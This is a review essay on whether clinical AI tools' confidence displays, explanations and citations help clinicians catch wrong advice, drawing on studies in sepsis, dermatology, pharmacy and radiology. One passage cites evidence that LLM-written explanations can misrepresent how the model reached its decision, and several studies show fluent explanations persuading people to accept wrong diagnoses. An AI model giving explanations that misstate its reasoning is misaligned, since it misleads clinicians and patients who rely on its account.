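*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often don't show when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a sepsis model predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis, but the doctor has to decide whether to give antibiotics now, order a culture or look again in an hour. She may disagree with the score and still go to see the patient because of it. An experiment that records only whether she expects sepsis would count the score as rejected advice,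 even if the visit led her to find internal bleeding.

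## Does showing the AI's confidence improve decisions?

Clinicians might avoid some of these mistakes if they could see which advice was least certain. Many tools therefore show a measure of confidence, such as the chance that a diagnosis is right or an interval around a risk score.

### One risk of 12%, shown seven ways

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 12% risk of developing sepsis in the next 24 hours. A designer could show this in at least seven ways.

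| Format | What the clinician sees | What it adds | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Sepsis risk: 12% | A number to compare with a treatment threshold | The time period, and how much data the estimate rests on |
| Natural frequency | Of 100 patients like this one, 12 will develop sepsis within 24 hours | Whom the number describes, and over what time | What makes a patient "like this one" |
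| Risk band | Medium risk | A quick way to sort patients | The cut-offs, since 11% and 29% may look the same |
| Colour code | An amber light | A signal she can take in at a glance | Whether the colour stands for risk or for confidence |
| Interval | 12% (3% to 31%) | How imprecise the estimate is | Errors that come from bad data or a change in the hospital |
| Ranked options | Influenza 58%, drug reaction 20%, sepsis 12% | Other explanations to consider | Diseases missing from the list |
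| Notice | 12%. Few patients in the training data resemble this one | A reason to doubt the number | Whether the true risk is higher or lower |

In the ranked list, the 12% is instead the chance that sepsis explains the patient's symptoms now. It would fall if the tool added another plausible disease.

A percentage can be unclear when a tool doesn't say what it refers to. A scoping review of 130 papers, published up to March 2024, covered clinical tools that were in use or open to the public. One was a sleep apnoea calculator that could show a result of 30.9% with the label "low risk". This could mean that 31 in 100 similar patients have the condition, that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects her for 31% of the time she is asleep. A natural frequency, such as "31 in 100 similar patients", would make the intended meaning clear.

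Risk bands and colours can mislead when their cut-offs don't match the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 10%, as in the earlier example, a patient at 12% should get it, but a tool that calls everything below 20% low risk would show her in green. Only 35 of the 130 papers explained how the tool sorted patients into categories, and 17 of those used arbitrary cut-offs. One tool counted a risk as medium from 50% and as high above 75%, whatever the treatment. Colours also mean different things in different tools. One used green for low risk and another used greener shades for smaller error, so a high risk that the model could estimate precisely would be red in the first and green in the second.

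Most of the tools showed only a probability, and very few showed how uncertain that probability was. Of the 90 papers that described some expression of uncertainty about the outcome, 68 used a plain statement such as "risk of 70%". Only one paper tested how its display of uncertainty, an "unsure" result, affected decisions. The other displays may well be good, but their effect on decisions was not tested.

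### What a low-confidence warning has to do

A warning can help only if it changes what the clinician does. Suppose that without warnings she would follow the AI every time. The warnings then change her number of right decisions by

n × q × (h − a)

Here n is the number of cases with a warning. Among those cases, q is the share in which she acts on the warning, h is how often she is right when she does, and a is how often the AI is right.

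Suppose the tool shows a warning for 30 of 100 patients, and the AI is right for half of those 30. If the clinician rechecks all 30 and is right for 70% of them, she makes six more right decisions than if she had accepted the AI's answers (30 × (0.7 − 0.5)). If she notices only half the warnings, she gains three. If she is too rushed to do better than the AI, she gains nothing. If the warnings fall on patients at random, so that the AI is right for 80% of those flagged, and she is still right for 70%, rechecking all 30 leaves her with three fewer right decisions.

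So showing the AI's confidence can improve decisions only if the confidence separates right advice from wrong advice, the clinician notices it, and she has a better option than following the advice when confidence is low. Calibration matters less here, as it does for sepsis alerts. These conditions mostly explain the results of the experiments below.

### Lay people judging moles and puzzles

Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that showing an AI's confidence helped people match their trust to its reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked whether the format was to blame. They recruited 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer to judge 15 pictures, three of melanomas and 12 of harmless moles. The participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. Each participant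 saw one of four displays, chosen at random:

- the AI's answer alone
- the answer with the AI's raw confidence, such as 82%
- the answer with its confidence after calibration, such as 72%
- the calibrated confidence as a frequency, such as "in 100 samples like this", the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would be benign.

Participants were right 53% of the time on their own and 67% with the AI, which was right 80% of the time. When participants disagreed with the AI, those who saw its confidence as a frequency were more likely to switch to its answer when that confidence was higher. Confidence had no detectable effect on switching when it was shown as a raw or calibrated percentage. Calibrating the percentage brought no significant benefit, but this was a weak test of calibration because the raw and calibrated figures differed by only about eight points on average.

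The frequency display may have worked because of its unusual wording. Its second number, 51, is roughly 72% of 72. If the AI's confidence were 95%, the display would show 95 and 90. Confidence rises by 23 points from 72% to 95%, but the second number rises by 39. Participants may have responded to this wider spread, or misread 51 as the number of benign moles in 100. A plainer sentence, such as "of 100 moles like this one, 72 are benign", might not have had the same effect.

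None of the displays reduced over-reliance. When participants' first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 44% of cases with no confidence figure, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with the frequency. Each group had only 18 to 24 such cases, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

The confidence figures were also of little use for spotting the AI's errors. The AI was wrong about three pictures, and its raw confidence in those answers was 94%, 82% and 64%. It was 94% confident that one of the melanomas was benign, and that figure would not have warned participants of the error however it was displayed. Before seeing the AI's answer, 86% of participants had recognised this melanoma as cancer.

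The frequency display did affect participants' confidence, which switch rates don't measure. When participants and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, those who saw no confidence figure became 13 points more confident on average, while those who saw the frequency became 2.5 points less confident. In a clinic, a doctor who is less sure of a wrong diagnosis may order the test that corrects it, but this experiment couldn't test that because participants could only answer benign or cancer.

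In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing an AI's probabilities helped people solve visual puzzles and logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time. The twenty people who saw its probability for every possible answer solved 60.5% of the puzzles, not significantly more than people who saw only its answer. On the logic questions, people scored 47% with the probabilities and 48.5% without them.

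The logic result combines two opposite changes. People who saw probabilities accepted fewer of the AI's right answers (55% compared with 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (35% compared with 27.5%). With 20 people in each group, neither change is certain, but together they suggest that the probabilities made people more sceptical of the AI in general, without making them much better at telling when it was wrong.

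On the puzzles, people did not use all the information in the AI's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever the probabilities of its top two options were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, nine percentage points more than the participants. The researchers applied it after the experiment, to the same participants' answers, so this figure may be somewhat too high.

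### Pharmacists and therapists

Health professionals know more about their task than these participants did, so they are more likely to have a better option than following the AI when it is unsure. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested 30 American pharmacists on the routine task of checking whether the pills in a bottle match the prescription. Each compared 100 pairs of pictures with an AI's help and 100 without.

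All the pharmacists saw checkboxes showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched, and half also saw a histogram of the AI's predictions. To produce the histogram, the AI identified each picture 50 times with random parts of its network switched off, so its answers varied more when it was less certain. The researchers chose pictures that gave the AI a far higher error rate than its usual 1.5%. Its advice to accept or reject the pill was right for 82 of the 100 pictures.

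| | Pictures with AI | Right without AI | Right with checkboxes | Right with checkboxes and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pill, AI advises accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI advises rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pill, AI advises rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI advises accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All pictures | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

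(The pictures in the unaided round were different ones, so comparisons with the "without AI" column are rougher.)

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against advice to accept a wrong pill. We find this unconvincing because the study tested it with only two pictures. Each group of 15 pharmacists made 30 such decisions in total. The group with the histogram got 25 right, and the group without it got 23 right.

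The table has better evidence in the cases where the AI advised rejecting the pill. There, the histogram group did better with both correct and wrong pills, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. When the AI advised accepting the pill, they seem mostly to have become more cautious, rejecting 5.9% of the correct pills, against 0.8% in the group with checkboxes alone. Over all the pictures, the histogram group made slightly fewer correct decisions than the checkbox group.

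When errors are rare, extra caution leads to more needless rejections for each wrong pill caught. In the experiment, where 24% of the pills were wrong, the histogram led to about two extra needless rejections for each extra wrong pill caught. Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. If 15 of 1,000 bottles held the wrong pill and the AI's advice were always right, the same percentages would mean about 50 extra needless rejections (985 × 5.1%) and 0.6 extra wrong pills caught (15 × 4.3%), or nearly 80 to one. A pharmacy might accept that ratio for a dangerous drug, but probably not for every bottle.

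The histogram group was also 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster per check, depending on the situation. But its members were about seven years younger on average, and each group had 15 people, so age or chance could explain the difference.

Lee and Tok (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, changed how the AI calculated its confidence as well as how it looked. Nine therapists experienced in stroke rehabilitation and 20 students and other health professionals judged how well patients moved in videos. The usual confidence figure is the model's highest probability. The new one depends on distance. The model represents each video as a point, and videos it treats as similar lie close together. If dₖ is the distance from the new video to the centre of category k, and d_max is the largest distance, the confidence in category k is

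exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where sₖ = 1 − dₖ/d_max

If a video is at distances of 2 and 8 from two categories, and the maximum distance is 10, the confidences are 65% and 35%. Even a video at the centre of one category and as far as possible from the other would get only 73%. Clinicians can therefore use the figure to rank cases, but they shouldn't read it as the chance that the AI is right.

The distance-based score was better than the usual one at identifying uncertain cases. Participants who saw it as a map of similar cases had an 8.2% higher rate of correct decisions than those who saw a number, and a 7.1% lower rate of changing their answers for the worse. These results are encouraging, and the participants had relevant training. But the map also let them open similar cases and see how well the AI had done on each case and how much therapists had agreed about it. These examples could account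 for much of the gain. Adding the same examples to the ordinary number and comparing the results would show how much.

Some participants had first tried different confidence cut-offs on past cases and seen how accurate the AI was above each one. Their rate of over-reliance was lower than that of other participants, by 3.6% with the number and 1.9% with the map. The effect is small, but a hospital could easily include this exercise when it introduces a tool.

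### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

Qazi and colleagues in Lahore ran the most direct test with physicians. In their earlier trial, planted errors in GPT-4o's advice had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. They then tested whether a warning could prevent some of that loss. They randomly divided 72 physicians with AI training into two groups to work on six written cases. Everyone could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.

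Under Qazi and colleagues' registered plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each give a confidence score for the recommendation, and the average would set the colour of the rating. The rating would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 88% average 91% and give an orange light, while ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75% and give a red one. Three ratings of 80% also give a red light, even though each rating means the recommendation is probably right. A red light therefore means "less certain than usual", and a physician who took it to mean "wrong" would reject good advice. The average also hides whether one model gave a very low rating or all three gave slightly low ones, which a physician might want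 to know.

Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes the trial's registry entry, gives the marking scheme. The best leading diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable one earned 9. Each plausible alternative, each correct finding for or against a diagnosis, and each suitable next step earned up to one point. The final score was the percentage of available points earned.

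Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the interval includes a very small benefit. The gain is about half as large as the drop that the planted errors caused in the earlier trial, but this comparison is loose because the two trials used different models.

We find this the most encouraging result on confidence displays so far. The physicians were well placed to benefit, because the warning appeared beside the recommendation and they had their usual references and, according to the plan, an average of 12.5 minutes per case to check it. A hospital should still be careful about buying a traffic-light display based on this result, for several reasons.

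Half the recommendations were wrong, and the 7.6 points are an average over the wrong and right ones. The table shows three hypothetical pairs of effects, one for wrong recommendations and one for right ones, that give the same average. It also shows what the average would be for each pair if only 5% of the recommendations were wrong.

| Effect when the advice is wrong | Effect when it is right | Average if half is wrong | Average if 5% is wrong |
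|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| +20.2 | −5 | +7.6 | −3.7 |
| +10.2 | +5 | +7.6 | +5.3 |

In the second row, the cues help physicians reject bad advice but also make them doubt good advice, and in ordinary use they would do more harm than good. This is realistic, because the pharmacists' histogram and the probabilities on the logic questions both seem to have led people to reject some right answers. In the third row, the cues also reassure physicians about good advice, and most of the benefit would remain. Qazi and colleagues plan to release the participants' data when the paper is published, which should let others work out which row fits best.

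The rating also has to be right, and planting the errors may have made that unusually easy. The researchers introduced flaws into some of ChatGPT's recommendations, so when GPT-5.1 rated a flawed one, the recommendation probably contradicted the model's own answer. With a real mistake, GPT-5.1's own answer would often contain the same error, and the other two models' answers might too. Physicians would then see an orange or even a green light beside wrong advice, and might check it less carefully than if there had been no light. A trial could test this by using the model's own errors, as the Nottingham mammography study did.

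The same physicians saw both cues, so the trial can't show which one helped. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can change how often physicians follow the AI but can't help them tell which advice to reject. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied on an AI more when given any accuracy figure for it, even 50% on a yes-or-no task, which is no better than chance. The case rating therefore seems more likely to have helped, but testing this would require four groups (neither cue, each cue alone, and both). A fifth group with colours assigned at random would show whether physicians used the information in the rating or just became more careful because they saw a coloured light.

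This study is a preprint from June 2026, and peer reviewers may find problems with it. The physicians also had training in using LLMs (at least ten hours, according to the plan), so the effect could be larger or smaller for physicians without that training.

### The case for leaving the number off

Some designers prefer not to show a number, because a precise figure suggests more certainty than the model has. Aletheia's developers left percentages off their diagnosis list for this reason. The same concern applies to risk scores, since a risk of 12% looks the same whether it is based on 10,000 similar patients or 25.

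There is some evidence that showing a confidence figure makes the AI's advice more persuasive. In an exploratory analysis by Cao and colleagues, people who saw the calibrated percentage had about four times the odds of switching to the AI's answer as people who saw no confidence figure (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 14), after adjustment for other factors. If persuasion is the main effect, showing the figure will increase over-reliance whenever the advice is wrong.

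But in other experiments, the pharmacists who saw a histogram and the people who saw probabilities on the logic questions were generally harder to persuade. Advice without a confidence figure can still mislead people. Pharmacists who saw only the checkboxes wrongly rejected 19% of correct pills when the AI told them to, compared with about 5% without AI. In the skin cancer experiment, the people who saw no confidence figure grew most confident in mistakes they shared with the AI.

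We think the objection is correct for many diagnosis tools built on LLMs, whose percentages often do not match their accuracy. It is much weaker for a risk score that has passed a calibration test at the hospital, because the clinician needs to compare the number with her treatment threshold. If a tool's confidence is only reliable for ranking cases, a designer can replace the percentage with a note that the tool is less certain than usual about this patient.

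### Advice for designers, from best to least supported

The strongest recommendations follow from arithmetic and do not need a trial. Before showing confidence, a hospital should check on its own cases that the AI's advice is wrong more often when its confidence is low. If it is not, the hospital should not show the confidence figure. Bands and colours should change at the level of risk where the recommended action changes. The display should state the outcome, time period and patient group for each probability.

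Moderate evidence supports not relying on a confidence percentage alone to prevent over-reliance. Adding one brought no significant gain in experiments by Cao and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues, but these were small and their participants were not clinicians. Support is also moderate for counting both the correct advice users reject and the wrong advice they accept when testing a display. If a vendor reports only how many errors its warning caught, the warning may just make users more cautious about all advice, which any tool can do by showing more warnings.

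Warnings about particular cases are promising when they appear beside the AI's advice and clinicians have the time and references to check it. The evidence is one preprint that used planted errors, plus the smaller studies of pharmacists and therapists, which had mixed results or changed several parts of the display at once. We would try these warnings in a hospital that can measure their effect on both kinds of error, but we would not yet recommend them as a standard feature.

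The choice of format has the weakest support. Frequencies are a sensible default for explaining a patient's risk, because earlier research suggests that people understand them better than percentages, but the evidence that they improve reliance on AI comes from testing an unusual sentence on 50 lay people. None of these experiments separately tested an interval or a notice that the patient is unlike the training data. Adding a notice has little downside if it rarely appears. If it appears for a third of patients, clinicians will probably learn to ignore it, as they do with repeated drug alerts.

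## Do explanations and citations help clinicians catch errors?

A clinician who sees a low-confidence warning learns that the AI's advice may be wrong, but not where the mistake is. If the tool also shows reasons, she might find the mistake. But if the reasons for wrong advice look as good as the reasons for right advice, they will only make her more likely to follow the advice, whether it is right or wrong.

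### Four kinds of reason

When an AI tool classifies a mole in a photograph as melanoma, it can support that answer with a heatmap, similar past cases, written reasoning or cited sources.

A *heatmap* colours the parts of the picture that most affected the answer. If the brightest area is a ruler lying beside the mole, a dermatologist can see that the AI relied on something irrelevant. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explaining skin cancer tools, 17 of which used image-based explanations, most often Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM can highlight a broad region instead of the exact structure, according to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*. Other heatmaps may change substantially after small changes to the picture. Even a steady heatmap centred on the mole shows only which areas affected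 the answer, and it could look much the same if the answer were "harmless".

A tool can also show *similar past cases*, the pictures the AI treats as most like the new one. If half of them turned out to be harmless moles, the dermatologist has a reason to doubt an answer of melanoma. This works only if the tool shows the closest cases whatever their diagnosis. If it shows only past melanomas, she won't see the harmless moles that looked just as similar.

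*Written reasoning* might mention an irregular border and several colours, which the dermatologist can look for in the photograph. But an LLM can write a plausible case for either answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these explanations can misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

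Reading the sources an AI tool cites could help a clinician catch an invented fact or an outdated rule, but it won't reveal that the tool misread a photograph. For example, the tool may describe a mole's smooth border as irregular and cite a guideline that correctly says melanomas often have irregular borders.

### What a convincing explanation is worth

An explanation helps a clinician catch errors only if explanations for wrong answers convince her less often than explanations for right ones. Let s be the share of right answers whose explanation convinces her, and t the share of wrong answers whose explanation does. After she reads a convincing explanation, the odds that the AI is right are

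odds after = odds before × s/t

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. If s is 90% and t is 30%, a convincing explanation raises the odds to 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. An unconvincing one lowers the probability to 36%, so she should go back to the case.

If t is 85% instead, a convincing explanation raises the probability that the answer is right only from 80% to 81%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 73%. The explanation gives her almost no information, but it may well make her more confident in the answer.

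### Fluent explanations of skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these explanations with a prediction that came with a confidence figure but no reasons. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. In the first part of the study, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were melanomas or harmless. Each person saw 12 pictures, and the AI got ten right and two wrong. The table shows how the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

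| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation written by an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The four displays rank in the same order in every column. Displays that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them judge it.

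The LLM's explanations still gave the best average results, because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same size, lay people would do better with the explanations than with the bare prediction as long as the AI was wrong on less than 42% of the pictures (4.8/(4.8 + 6.5)). But an average counts all errors equally. Most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles, and a wrong explanation that leads someone not to see a doctor about a melanoma does far more harm than a needless appointment.

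This pattern is partly due to how the researchers produced the explanations. One model chose the diagnosis, and the researchers then asked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, only to explain it. Its explanations therefore supported every diagnosis, including the wrong ones. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. The explanation said that one half of the mole did not match the other, which plausibly described the picture but did little to justify the diagnosis.

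Poor explanations also convinced lay people. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, people gained more from poor LLM explanations than from poor heatmaps (by 12 points) or poorly chosen similar images (by 9 points). This benefit came from following a right answer for a weak reason, and the same habit does harm when the answer is wrong.

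### Why physicians seemed to resist

In the second part of the study, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience named the three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin disease. This task was much harder. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, while the AI was correct about 79% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised the physicians' accuracy by 25.8 percentage points. Seeing the prediction with an LLM explanation raised it by 17.7 points, the smallest gain of the four displays, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.268). Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them.

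In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), an article from MIT, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people may form an opinion from the explanation itself. This is plausible, but the physicians' resistance may also be partly due to their low starting accuracy. They started out right about only one picture in nine, so even if they had copied every wrong prediction, their accuracy on those pictures would have fallen by only about 12 points, assuming the pictures were no harder for them than the rest. The lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could have fallen much further.

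Relative self-reliance would be a better measure, but it would also be imprecise because so few first answers were right. The comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because they did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, so experience probably offers some protection.

The LLM explanations had one advantage for physicians: their confidence in their diagnoses matched their accuracy more closely with the explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This could be useful even if a physician's first diagnosis is no better, because a physician who knows she is unsure can refer the patient or order a test. For lay people, the explanations had the opposite effect when the AI was wrong.

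Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Half the groups gave a first answer before seeing it, and the other half saw it at once and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way, but seeing the AI's answer first seemed to make people more deferential, which the researchers defined as being right only about pictures that the AI also got right. Among physicians given LLM explanations, it raised the deferential share by 19 percentage points. The average rise among lay people was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), its account of the published study, Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI) presents seeing the AI's answer first as the weak point in physicians' resistance.

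We would treat the 19-point difference with caution. The experiment divided 153 physicians among eight groups, so each group had about 19 people and the difference amounts to three or four of them. The definition also counts physicians as deferential when their errors on the pictures the AI missed had nothing to do with the AI. With an accuracy of 11.5%, about 78% of physicians would get two such pictures wrong without any AI (0.885 × 0.885).

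### Citations as a reason to change one's mind

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians used CORA, a tool that searches guidelines and a dermatology textbook, passes the most relevant passages to an LLM, and shows the LLM's answer with the passages it cites. This method is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer and passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their first choice.

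Accuracy rose by about 12 points, as reported earlier, because the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported the AI's answer.

| Did a citation seem to support the AI's answer? | AI right, physician first wrong: adopted the right answer | AI wrong, physician first right: kept the right answer |
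|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The worrying results are in the right-hand column, where the AI contradicted a physician's right answer. Physicians almost always kept their answer when the AI gave no supporting citation, but gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when it did. The numbers are small and the 95% confidence intervals for how often physicians kept the right answer are wide (17% to 53% with a supporting citation and 79% to 100% without), but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

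It is less certain that the citations caused the change, because the researchers did not assign supporting citations at random. They relied on physicians' own ratings, made after seeing the AI's answer. A physician already leaning towards that answer may have read the cited passage generously, and one who was sure of her own answer may have dismissed it. The researchers told physicians to judge the passage separately from whether they believed the answer, which probably reduced this bias but may not have removed it.

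No group saw the answers without citations, so the study can't show that physicians would have resisted wrong answers better without them. It also can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of thinking again. Chanda and colleagues cite another experiment in which citations raised people's trust in an LLM's answers even when the citations were random. This supports the idea that citations persuade, but the participants were not experts, and the researchers measured their reported trust rather than their behavior.

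We can also use the counts to estimate roughly how strongly a supporting citation indicated that the AI was right. The table covers 219 disagreements in which either the physician or the AI was right at first. The AI was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements with a supporting citation (84%) and in 50 of the 75 without one (67%). In the formula above, s is 121/171, or 71%, and t is 23/48, or 48%, so a supporting citation multiplied the odds that the AI was right by only about 1.5.

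The physicians reacted much more strongly than that. They sided with the AI in about 75% of disagreements where it had a supporting citation and 25% of those where it did not. These figures assume that physicians who gave up a right answer took the AI's. As described earlier, citations were a better guide to whether the LLM was right over all the questions than in these disagreements. The comparison is loose because the result for all questions uses a majority vote of three physicians, but stated confidence may similarly be least useful when the person and the AI disagree.

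Giving citations too much weight led to errors in both directions. The physicians gave up 17 correct answers of their own and failed to adopt 61 correct answers from the AI. In 33 of those 61 cases they saw no supporting citation, although the AI was right twice as often as they were in such disagreements. Chanda and colleagues emphasise the 17 abandoned answers, which is defensible because a hospital may feel more responsible for mistakes that its tool introduces. But a tool that made physicians more suspicious of every citation could easily do more harm than good.

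A genuine, accurate passage can appear to support a wrong answer. Suppose an AI recommends the antibiotic doxycycline for a pregnant woman with rosacea, a condition that reddens the face, and cites a guideline passage that recommends doxycycline for rosacea. The passage is about the right disease, but it is the wrong basis for treating this patient because doctors generally avoid the drug in pregnancy. Chanda and colleagues make the same general point, that a source can match the topic without containing the evidence that makes the answer right.

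They suggest that tools could flag weak search results, show whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject, and require an explicit check before the physician changes an answer. The third idea seems less promising than the first two, because physicians in this study already had to rate every passage before changing an answer, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and they still gave up those 15 right answers. The urology chatbot in *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) also shows the source text. Showing the text saves clinicians time but doesn't ensure that they will notice what the passage leaves out.

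### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience and gave each 20 published cases, with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

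| Advice shown | LLM right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | +2.5 points | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover advice with right and wrong explanations. For the list, the last two columns count only the diagnosis in first place.)

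Radiologists who saw the LLM's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct the LLM's errors. The last column supports this conclusion only in part, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses less often with the reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with a short answer.

Radiologists were more accurate overall with the reasoning than with the short answer, by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Part of this gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. Since radiologists followed right diagnoses about nine times in ten, one extra right case could account for up to 4.5 points. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But when the researchers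 kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, the radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. This comparison removes differences in whether the advice was right, but it also leaves out the cases in which the form of advice could have made the most difference.

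The result for lists matters because many diagnosis tools produce them. In one case, a woman who had been blind in her right eye for years had a mass behind that eye and others in her liver. The step-by-step answer gave the correct diagnosis, melanoma of the eye, based on the connection between her long-standing eye problem and the spread to other organs. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma among its five diagnoses.

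Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can seem complete, so physicians stop looking for one that is missing. They cite older psychological research in which people judged how complete a branching diagram of possible causes was. The apparent completeness of the lists could explain why radiologists followed so many wrong ones. But each diagnosis came with a justification, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of options from that of the extra text.

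### Why the results differ

Although their conclusions differ, none of the three studies shows that explanations or citations help clinicians reject wrong advice more often than the answer alone does. The primary care physicians in the first study resisted wrong predictions about equally well with or without an explanation. The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with detailed reasoning as with a short answer. Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group without citations. Jabbour and colleagues had similarly found that explanations did little to protect hospital clinicians from a biased model.

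The evidence conflicts more clearly on whether written explanations improve accuracy overall. They helped radiologists more than a short answer did, but appeared to help primary care physicians assessing skin images less than a prediction alone did. The short answers in radiology averaged 63 words and often included a brief rationale, while the predictions for skin images had none. The LLM in the radiology cases also chose its own diagnosis and could improve it by reasoning, whereas the explanations for skin images were for a diagnosis another model had already chosen, so even an excellent explanation could not make it more accurate.

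The radiologists were also working in their own specialty, and the case descriptions stated many of the findings that the LLM used. If the reasoning mentioned masses in the liver, a radiologist could confirm them in a few seconds and then consider whether the diagnosis explained them. "Irregular border" is harder to check, because many borders are slightly irregular and it takes experience to judge when one is irregular enough to matter. The physicians reading citations could check the AI's answer against the cited passage, but an answer that matches the passage may still not fit the patient.

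A study of specialists supports the idea that expertise matters. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's prediction alone and with explanations resembling those a dermatologist would give. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanations. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that such explanations also increased dermatologists' trust and confidence. This is welcome when the AI is right, but the results for lay people in the first study show that an explanation can also increase confidence in wrong answers.

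### What makes an explanation a check

An explanation can help a clinician catch an error if it contains a claim she can check against something else, such as the scan, a laboratory result or the text of a guideline. She can check "The potassium was 6.1 this morning" by opening the result, but "The overall picture strongly suggests kidney failure" contains nothing specific to look up. The claim doesn't have to describe how the model worked. If a potassium of 6.1 is essential to the diagnosis and the laboratory reported 4.1, she has found an error, even if the model never used potassium.

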